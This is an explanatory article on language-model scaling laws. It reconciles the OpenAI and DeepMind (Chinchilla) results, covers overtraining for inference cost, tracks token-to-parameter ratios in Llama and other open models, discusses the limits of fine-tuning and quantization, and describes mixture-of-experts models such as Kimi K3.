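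From the model sizes in the DeepMind study, Pearce and Song derived an approximate relation between the total count and the count without embeddings, written here as M:

total = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

A model with 1 million non-embedding parameters (M) has about 4.7 million embedding parameters, while one with 1 billion has about 47 million. Between these two models, M grows 1,000-fold but the total grows only about 180-fold, so a researcher who tracks M alone will overestimate how fast model size grows.

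Pearce and Song used DeepMind's loss formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in OpenAI's size range, then analysed the curves without counting embedding parameters. The exponent a was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. DeepMind's formula therefore roughly reproduces OpenAI's result when it is applied to small models using OpenAI's method.

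They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Switching from OpenAI's learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind had proposed that the switch would lower it.

The same change in counting explains much of the difference between the two compute laws. In 2020 OpenAI fitted the loss to a power of compute with no floor and found an exponent of 0.057 before adjusting for batch size. The DeepMind data give an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, but only for the part of the loss above the floor, E. When Pearce and Song left out the floor, the embeddings and the larger models, they got 0.066 to 0.069, close to OpenAI's figure.

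#### Repeating the 2020 experiments

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI's scale, in 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They began with a setup close to OpenAI's and changed one thing at a time.

| Setup | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
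|---|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI's unadjusted estimate was 0.88. OpenAI lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batches that were too large for small models. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they made a similar correction.

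The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left this layer out of its compute estimates. Omitting it understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the study and by about 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI had used 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For the smallest models, this was at least as long as the best run would have been, so they needed extra text to get past it. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to require a lot of text, which made the best number of tokens seem to grow slowly as compute increased. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

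The final change was to the optimizer. With OpenAI's batches of half a million tokens, a small model trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size and smoothed the optimizer's running averages more when batches were small. The exponent was then about 0.5, and the model size predicted for Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

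They got this result with a learning rate that never decayed, so a carefully matched schedule isn't needed to get DeepMind's exponents. Such a schedule does lower the loss, and it does so more for larger models.

One weakness is that Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer with runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio. They thought a large effect unlikely. The tuned settings also worked on a second collection of text, and at small scales the original settings had already favoured higher ratios.

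The two explanations overlap, since both involve parameters that OpenAI left out. Porian and colleagues add the warmup and tuning problems, which Pearce and Song's analysis could not detect. All of these problems fade as models grow. OpenAI's law therefore described its small models reasonably well, given how OpenAI had trained them and counted their parameters, but its slope did not continue to the size of GPT-3.

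### How far the ratio depends on the data

Later studies mostly support equal growth of parameters and tokens, but several find a different ratio. The distinction matters because the exponents and the ratio depend on different constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the ratio from the loss formula and notes that it is nearly constant because α and β are about equal. In that case

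D / N = (B / A)^(1/α)

With α at 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. Because the power 1/α is nearly 3, small changes in A or B change the best ratio a lot. If B fell by a tenth, the best ratio would drop from 20 to about 15.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) uses an exponent of one third for both terms. The ratio is then the cube of B / A, and the part of the loss above E falls as C^(−1/6). That exponent, 0.167, lies between the values from DeepMind's constants and from the refitted constants. The paper found that its exponents fit the Chinchilla data well, as well as Farseer, another collection of training runs. On its account, changes to a model's design or training text alter the two coefficients but not the exponents.

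Newer training text does seem to need fewer tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found an optimum of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two recent collections of web text. This ratio showed no clear trend with compute and was similar for every text-selection method the researchers tried. In the simplified formula above, lowering the ratio from 20 to 11 requires B to be only 19% lower relative to A. The models also differed from DeepMind's, so the text may not account for the whole change.

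The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported in 2024 that better text shifts the best split of compute towards larger models. It found an exponent a of 0.578 for OpenWebText2, which it considered its best collection, while Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection. They suggested that DeepSeek had probably repeated some of the text, because the collection holds only about 30 billion tokens, and that repetition rather than quality had raised the exponent.

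Porian and colleagues also questioned a finding by the developers of MiniCPM, a small language model, that the best ratio of text to parameters was much higher than DeepMind's. The MiniCPM developers attributed the difference to improvements in model design since 2022. But the models Porian and colleagues trained included most of those improvements, and their best ratios stayed near DeepMind's.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) argues that a billion good tokens can be worth far more than a billion noisy or repetitive ones, and adds terms for data quality to the loss formula. If quality can substitute for quantity, no single ratio of text to parameters can apply to all text. The amount of text in a token also varies. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures text in bytes and fits the best amount, with a separate exponent for bytes per token. If that exponent is close to 1, the ratio should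 be stated in tokens, and if it is close to 0, in bytes.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) criticized the formula itself. It refitted the formula to the 245 reconstructed DeepMind runs and obtained exponents of 0.513 and 0.487. Two flexible statistical methods that assume no particular equation predicted runs left out of the fit better than the formula did. They implied roughly the same split, so the equal-growth result does not depend on the formula being exactly right.

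*Skaling* (2026) proposes a different equation and tests it on the Farseer runs. When the researchers fitted the new equation and DeepMind's formula to the full set of runs and extrapolated to larger models, the new equation had about a third of the error, though the two were almost equal on the most distant runs. When they fitted only an L-shaped subset of the runs, DeepMind's formula had about six times the new equation's error on the most distant runs.

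Such extrapolations also depend on which training runs are used in the fit. If every model in a study trains on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, model size and the amount of text rise together, and no analysis can separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested whether 24 published designs covered a wide enough range of ratios to support extrapolation. Thirteen did not, including three that used only one ratio.

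## Why developers then trained small models on far more text

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model, which rose quickly once large numbers of people began using language models. A developer can reduce that cost by overtraining a smaller model, which means training it on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. The extra training costs more, but the developer saves money on every answer the model generates. In 2024 Meta trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times the 160 billion given by the rule.

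### Lifetime cost

A dense model needs about 6 × N operations for each training token and 2 × N for each token at inference. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the two. If S is the number of tokens the model reads and writes for users over its lifetime, then

lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

DeepMind had looked for the lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of training compute. Sardana and colleagues instead looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the least compute over its lifetime, including both training and use. A smaller model uses less compute per token, but it needs more training text to reach the same loss.

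Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, its predicted loss is 1.974, of which the size term contributes 0.081 and the text term 0.075. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size term to 0.104, so the text term has to fall to 0.053 to keep the same loss. That takes about 3.6 trillion tokens and raises training compute by 30%, or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At inference the smaller model uses 70 billion fewer operations per token, so its total compute, including training, falls below Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion served tokens.

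The table applies the same calculation to other sizes. All four models have Chinchilla's predicted loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Served tokens to break even | Lifetime compute with 10 trillion served tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | – | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 0.9 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
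| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | about 810 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

Moderate overtraining takes little extra compute. Cutting the model from 70 to 50 billion parameters raises the training compute needed to match Chinchilla by only 6%, while cutting it to 20 billion parameters more than triples it. By this formula, no model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could match Chinchilla, however much text it was trained on, because its size term alone would be too large.

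The best size for a given demand follows from comparing two ways of lowering the loss. Making the model 1% larger raises the whole lifetime cost by 1%, whereas adding 1% more text raises only the training part. The cheapest model for a given loss therefore satisfies

α × A / N^α = (1 + S / 3D) × β × B / D^β

If a model serves no tokens, this is the condition for compute-optimal training. If it serves three times as many tokens as it trained on, the factor in brackets is 2, and the best model is smaller and trained for longer than the compute-optimal one. In the example, 35 billion parameters is the best size for a model that will serve about 9.4 trillion tokens. How far to overtrain depends on the ratio of served tokens to training tokens, so a widely used model can still be close to compute-optimal if it was also trained on a very large amount of text.

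Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically for many combinations of quality and demand. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects to serve only 100 billion tokens, the best choice is only slightly smaller, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18% more text. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of lifetime compute. These figures use DeepMind's published constants, which overestimate how much text compute-optimal training needs. With the refitted constants and 20 tokens per parameter for the larger model, the same reduction in size saves about 40% of lifetime compute.

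### From operations to money

Counting operations understates the cost of inference. In training, chips typically run at 40% to 60% of their peak speed. When a model writes an answer token by token, the chips spend most of their time reading parameters from memory, and Sardana and colleagues cite rates as low as 1% of peak speed. Processing the user's text is much more efficient because the model can handle it all in one pass.

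They assumed an average request of 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, based on real usage. If chips run at 50% of peak speed when training and processing input, but at 1% when generating output, each served token takes on average about 38 times as much chip time as the same number of operations in training. If an hour on a chip costs the same for training and inference, the 35-billion-parameter model in the example breaks even after only 67 billion served tokens, or about 235 million requests. A busy service can use its chips more efficiently by processing many requests together, so its break-even point lies between 67 billion and 2.5 trillion served tokens.

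Sardana and colleagues found a similar gap for a Chinchilla-sized model that serves 2 trillion tokens. It uses only 1.3% more operations than the model that minimizes compute, but costs 36% more than the model that minimizes price. Their estimate is based on running inference on cheaper chips, with parameters compressed to 8 bits.

The formula also requires a developer to predict demand before training. Demand may depend on the model's size, since people may use a faster model more. But parameter count is an imperfect guide to speed. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* that one model can take up to 3.5 times as long to respond as another of the same size, depending on their design. Besides training and inference, developers also use compute for experiments, which accounted for most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to press reports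 cited in Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### Whether loss keeps falling

DeepMind fitted its formula almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. To test larger ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and most of the others on no more than 1,000. Loss kept falling as the ratio increased, and average scores on a broad set of tests rose as loss fell.

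An earlier blog post by Harm de Vries suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never catch up. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for this, since no model stopped improving. But the refitted formula also implies a limit, at about 15% of Chinchilla's size, even though it predicts that a 150-million-parameter model would still be improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. The experiment therefore shows that long training keeps helping, but not that a very small model could eventually match any larger one.

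It also showed that extra text helps less than the usual fits predict. When Sardana and colleagues fitted DeepMind's equation only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, the equation overestimated the gains from much longer training. Adding the longer runs made the fitted curve flatter and raised its floor, E, from 0.17 to 1.45. None of the fitted curves matched the smallest model's longest runs well. The 20-billion-parameter model in the table above would therefore probably need more than 16 trillion tokens.

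### Meta's Llama models

Meta had already applied this reasoning in February 2023, with the release of its four LLaMA models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected in *LLaMA* that DeepMind's rule does not account for inference, which becomes critical once a model serves many users. They wrote that, for a given level of performance, a smaller model trained for longer is ultimately cheaper to run. Under the rule, a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on about 200 billion tokens, but they found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

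Meta published the sizes and token counts of its models, so their history is unusually easy to follow. The table lists the smallest and largest LLaMA models and some of their successors, with training compute calculated as 6 × N × D.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² |
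| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

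Even in the first LLaMA generation, parameter count was a poor guide to performance. LLaMA 13B had less than a thirteenth of GPT-3's parameters and used a quarter of its training compute, but it scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests with results for both models. It could also run on a single V100 chip. LLaMA 65B, which was close to Chinchilla in size, training text and compute, scored slightly higher on most of these tests but lower on the MMLU exam questions. Touvron and colleagues thought the lower MMLU score might be because they had used only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while other developers had used up to 2 terabytes of books.

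Between February 2023 and April 2024, the parameter count of the smallest Llama model rose by about a fifth, a change that would barely show on a chart, while its training compute rose 18-fold. Llama 3 8B took more compute to train than Chinchilla and over twice as much as GPT-3.

Compute-optimal training for a model the size of Llama 3 8B would have stopped at about 200 billion tokens, according to Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter post from the time. The post quotes Meta's announcement, in which the company acknowledged that larger models could match these results with less training compute but preferred smaller ones because they are more efficient at inference. As a rough estimate, the refitted loss formula gives a model with 33 billion parameters and 660 billion training tokens the same predicted loss as Llama 3 8B, for less than a fifth of the training compute. The compute saved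 by running the smaller model would offset its extra training compute after about 12 trillion served tokens. This calculation extends the formula well beyond the data used to fit it, and Meta's training text differed from DeepMind's. Because Meta let anyone download the model, much of the saving went to other people who ran it.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Llama 3.1 405B as approximately compute-optimal for its budget, and the smaller models as trained for much longer than is compute-optimal. To choose the larger model's size, Meta's researchers trained test models with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, found the best size at each budget, and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the largest test budget. The result was about 39 tokens per parameter. At DeepMind's ratio of 20, a model trained with the same compute would have had about 560 billion parameters.

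### How the ratio rose across open models

The same trend appears across other developers' open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had roughly 400 training tokens per active parameter, about 20 times what the 2022 rule recommends. The table shows a selection of the underlying data, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*.

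| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | BigScience | July 2022 | 379 billion | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 400 billion | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 19 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 9 trillion | 26 | 26 |
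| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | LG | July 2025 | 14 trillion | 438 | 438 |

Part of the growth in tokens per parameter corrected earlier undertraining. Developers had planned BLOOM and GLM-130B on the older pattern, with far too little text, so a trend that starts with these 2022 models includes the rise to 20 tokens per parameter as well as the later overtraining. From Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter in March 2022 to Kimi K2's 484 in July 2025, the ratio grew about 2.6-fold a year. From BLOOM to Kimi K2, it grew about sixfold a year.

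The largest dense models stayed much closer to the 2022 rule. Falcon-180B, Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B were all trained on fewer than 40 tokens per parameter. Each additional token takes more compute when a model has more parameters, and training these models on hundreds of tokens per parameter would have taken far more compute and text than their developers used. By contrast, Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter.

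Whether a sparse model counts as overtrained depends on whether one uses its active or total parameters. Kimi K2 was trained on far more than 20 tokens for each of its 32 billion active parameters, but slightly fewer than 20 for each of its 1 trillion total parameters. Epoch AI uses active parameters, but DeepMind derived the ratio of 20 from dense models, so it is only a rough standard for sparse ones.

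Some of the entries are estimates. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-1 was trained on 6.2 trillion tokens but labels the figure speculative, and *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of open models last updated in February 2026, lists the number as undisclosed.

### Why the leading models shrank

Developers published the sizes of open models, but not those of the most widely used models of 2023 and 2024. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated from prices and speeds that the best of these had roughly a tenth of GPT-4's leaked parameter count. He attributed the decrease to the 2022 compute-optimal scaling rule, the surge in demand, reasoning at inference, and the use of text written by AI models.

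The 2022 rule could reduce model size only once. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used for GPT-3 would train a model with about 51 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, and the compute used for Megatron-Turing NLG would train one with about 85 billion instead of 530 billion. After that switch, the optimal model size under the rule grows again with compute. In 2023, Falcon-180B was close to compute-optimal even though it was slightly larger than GPT-3. The rule alone therefore cannot explain why leading models stayed small or shrank as their training compute kept rising.

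#### Demand

Erdil argued that developers underestimated how many people would want to use their models. Until early 2023 they had mainly tried to minimise training compute. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, inference became a large part of their spending, so it made sense to train smaller models on more text. He pointed to Meta, which multiplied the training compute between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B without making the model larger.

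This pressure lasts as long as people use the models, but it doesn't keep shrinking them. In the lifetime-cost condition, the best degree of overtraining depends on S / D. If served tokens and training tokens grow at the same rate, that ratio stays constant, and larger training budgets again lead to larger models. Erdil thought that the jump in demand after GPT-4 had probably been faster than the growth still to come. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) summarised an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. When chips are scarce, developers have another reason to prefer a model that can serve more users on the same hardware.

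#### Distillation

Erdil also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably used distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In the simplest version, the larger model writes text and the small model trains on it. If the developer has access to the probabilities the larger model assigns to every possible next token, the small model can learn from these too. They carry more information at each position than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next.

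Distillation weakens the connection between parameters, tokens and quality. The formula 6 × N × D gives the small model's training compute but leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also means that the size of the models people use may be a poor guide to the size of the largest model a developer has trained. Erdil inferred that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled, as neither developer had published the details.

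#### Reasoning at inference

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. Erdil gave the example of a model that generates ten reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, or eleven in total, which raises S even if the number of users stays the same. The 35-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would then break even after about 230 billion visible tokens instead of 2.5 trillion, leaving aside processing the users' text. Speed also matters more, because a service that writes at human reading speed is fast enough if the user sees every token, but too slow if most of the tokens come before the answer.

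#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, lets a developer spend more compute on a model without adding parameters or tokens. If a dense model with 400 billion parameters writes text for one with 70 billion, generating each token takes 800 billion operations and training on it takes 420 billion. The total is almost three times the compute needed to train the same model on the same number of existing tokens. Discarding the weaker samples raises the total further. Erdil noted that a developer could keep the 2022 ratio of tokens to parameters and still put much more compute into the training text.

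In late 2024, not every laboratory had fully adopted synthetic data or reasoning at inference, so both could keep reducing model sizes for some time. But better chips favor larger models by making them affordable to run. Erdil also expected very small models to have limits that good training text could not overcome.

### The limits of overtraining

#### Fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that too much training before this step can make the fine-tuned model worse. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies at many points during training.

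Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on instruction-following data, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. It performed about as well as a version trained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each version and averaged three runs, so poor settings or chance are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

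The decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Larger models may be more robust, or this one may not have been trained long enough to decline. Llama 3 8B, at 1,875 tokens per parameter, falls between those two ratios.

Copies saved during a single run also differ in their learning rate. To rule this out as a cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of the same strength to each model's parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its error. With more training text, the error of the altered models first fell, then rose beyond a certain amount.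 Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and the rise began after less training text when that rate was higher.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, traced the problem to lowering the learning rate during the main training. They argue that this leaves the model at a point where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at several learning rates. Among versions that had learned the fine-tuning examples equally well, those fine-tuned at lower rates had lost less of their general ability.

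Developers can therefore avoid part of the damage by using a lower learning rate. But Springer and colleagues found that restricting how far the parameters can move also limits what the model learns from fine-tuning.

#### Compression

Developers often round a finished model's parameters to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, a step called quantization. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that overtrained models lose more from it. They trained 465 models, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters, at up to almost 900 tokens per parameter. The increase in loss from rounding to P bits followed the formula

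increase in loss = K × (D^c / N^d) × e^(−P / g)

where K, c, d and g are fitted constants. Since c and d were similar, the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter. It also grows by a constant factor with every bit removed. At very low precision and a high ratio, the damage from rounding grew faster than the benefit of more text, and further training made the compressed model worse.

This is a problem because developers use both overtraining and compression to make inference cheaper. If overtraining a small model makes compression more damaging, the savings from the two cannot simply be multiplied. A study by Ouyang and colleagues, cited in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), likewise found that low-bit compression harms fully trained models more than it harms larger or undertrained ones. The two kinds of damage may have a common cause,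 since Rofin and colleagues cite evidence that rounding errors also rise as the learning rate falls during training.

#### Repeated answers

Newer research suggests that some uses justify even more overtraining. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied models that answer the same question several times. If a model has a probability p of being right on each attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

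1 − (1 − p)^k

With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Roberts and colleagues added a term for the number of attempts, k, to DeepMind's loss formula and fitted it to 106 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. For a given budget, the best model was much smaller and trained on far more text than under the 2022 rule.

They checked this by training 21 additional overtrained models. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word, the best one had 37 million parameters and had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. It succeeded on 49.9% of the passages when allowed 27 attempts. A 455-million-parameter model with the same training compute, trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, was allowed only two attempts and succeeded on 27.3%. The best overtrained model scored higher on all eight tests, though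 on some of them both models almost always failed, as on one set of science questions where the scores were 0.14% and 0.07%.

Overtrained models still performed better after fine-tuning, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning, which fits the findings of Springer and colleagues. The advantage also depends on recognising a correct answer among many wrong ones. This is possible when a program can test the answers, as with much computer code, but harder for an essay or medical advice.

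None of these models had more than a billion parameters, and the tasks were short. Repeated attempts at short questions cannot test Erdil's argument that larger models would gain more as inference budgets grow. Erdil reasoned that small models may lose coherence over long texts or miss patterns needed for harder problems.

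## Mixture-of-experts models and the return of growth in total size

Overtraining kept many models small, but the largest open-weight models since late 2024 are mixture-of-experts models, and their total size is growing again. It rose from 671 billion parameters in December 2024 to 2.8 trillion in July 2026. These models still use fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did.

### How routing works

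Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was then the largest open-weight model. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, gives it 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. It has 93 layers, and all but one contain 896 experts. A newsletter summary of the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, describes what happens to a token in each of these layers:

1. The router scores all 896 experts for the token and selects the 16 with the highest scores.
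2. The layer compresses the 7,168 numbers that represent the token to 3,584.
3. Each selected expert turns these into 3,584 new numbers.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by a weight, adds up the 16 results and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers.
5. Two shared experts, which process every token, add their own output.

Nearly all of the model's parameters are in the experts. If each expert has the usual three weight matrices, the dimensions in the model card, *Kimi K3*, give 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million parameters per expert. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts total 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98% of the model. The 16 experts that process a token in each layer total 49 billion parameters across all layers, less than half of the active count. The rest of the active count is mostly attention and shared experts, which every token uses.

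*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that grew mainly through added experts. Its developers increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 and kept the number of active parameters at 33 billion. By the same calculation as for Kimi K3, the 64 extra experts added about 170 billion of the model's 688 billion total parameters.

Without correction during training, routers send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the model, this penalty becomes very hard to tune with 896 experts. Moonshot instead adds a correction to each expert's score and recalculates it from the scores in the whole batch, so that every expert receives about the same number of tokens. Each token goes to 16 experts, so in a batch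 of a million tokens each expert receives about 1,000,000 × 16 / 896, or 17,900. DeepSeek-V3 used similar corrections but changed them in fixed steps, which adapt more slowly when the load shifts. In the first few layers of its successor, a fixed rule assigns experts by the token's identity, without scoring (*DeepSeek-V4* (2026)).

### What the extra parameters cost

Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even with the 4-bit weights that Moonshot prepared for it, and it would need 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB, according to *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, an investor's October 2026 post on Eastmoney.

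Sparsity saves less memory traffic than the active count suggests. To produce one token for one user, the chips read only the active parameters, about 52 GB at 4 bits. But a service handles many users at once, and their tokens go to different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, the share of a layer's experts that a group of b tokens uses is

1 − (1 − 16/896)^b

The chips must read 1.8% of the expert weights to process one token, 64% for 56 tokens and 99% for 256 tokens. Even at 256 tokens, each expert processes fewer than five on average. The service needs thousands of simultaneous tokens before each expert processes enough of them to justify reading its weights.

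The experts are also spread over many chips, so data for each token has to be sent between chips. If a token's 16 experts are all on other chips, each layer sends out 16 × 3,584 numbers and gets as many back. Over 92 layers this comes to about 10.6 million numbers per token, and it would be twice as many if the layer did not compress the token first. Because of this traffic, Moonshot recommends in its announcement (Kimi, 2026) running the model on groups of at least 64 chips with fast links between them. During training, an overloaded chip would make all the others wait, so Moonshot reserves space on each chip for copies of busy experts.

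### The sparse records of 2021

In 2020, Google built GShard, a sparse model with more than 600 billion parameters, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). In January 2021 it presented Switch Transformer, the first published model with more than a trillion parameters, at 1.6 trillion. The newsletter article *Trillions of Parameters* reported at the end of 2021 that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had followed with WuDao 2.0, at 1.75 trillion. Alibaba presented M6-10T, with 10 trillion parameters, in autumn 2021.

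These models had 9 to 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but the counts were not comparable. Google trained Switch Transformer on C4, the web text it had used for T5. The 1.6-trillion-parameter version had 2,048 experts in each sparse layer but sent each token to only one of them. It therefore used less compute per token than T5-11B, a dense model with less than a hundredth as many parameters. A 395-billion-parameter version used about ten times as much compute per token as the larger one and did better on a reading-comprehension test.

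WuDao 2.0 was trained on 4.9 terabytes of images and Chinese and English text, whereas GPT-3 was trained only on text. Some of WuDao 2.0's parameters therefore served tasks that GPT-3 could not perform. Its total of 1.75 trillion includes the parameters of every expert.

M6-10T was also trained on images and text, mostly in Chinese. Alibaba trained it in ten days on 512 chips. If these had been A100s running continuously at their peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the run would have used 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of GPT-3's training compute. Alibaba saved much of the effort by having the layers share one set of parameters early in training. It gave each layer its own copy only later, so the model had 10 trillion separate parameters for only part of the run.

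Measured by total parameters, growth appeared to speed up in 2021. From GPT-3 to M6-10T, the largest total rose about 17-fold a year, while the largest dense model grew only 2.2-fold a year. By the same measure, growth seems to collapse in the following years. Kimi K3 has less than a third of M6-10T's parameters, though it received far more training and is a far better model.

### Scaling laws for sparse models

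DeepMind's loss formula has only one parameter count, so it cannot show how to divide a sparse model between active and idle parameters. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, added a measure of sparsity, S, which is the share of experts that a token does not use. For Kimi K3's 16 out of 896, S is 98.2%. Their formula is

L(N, D, S) = e + a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + d / ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)

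where N is the total parameter count and the other letters, apart from D, are fitted constants. The first three terms have the same form as DeepMind's. The last one lets the effect of sparsity depend on the model's total size.

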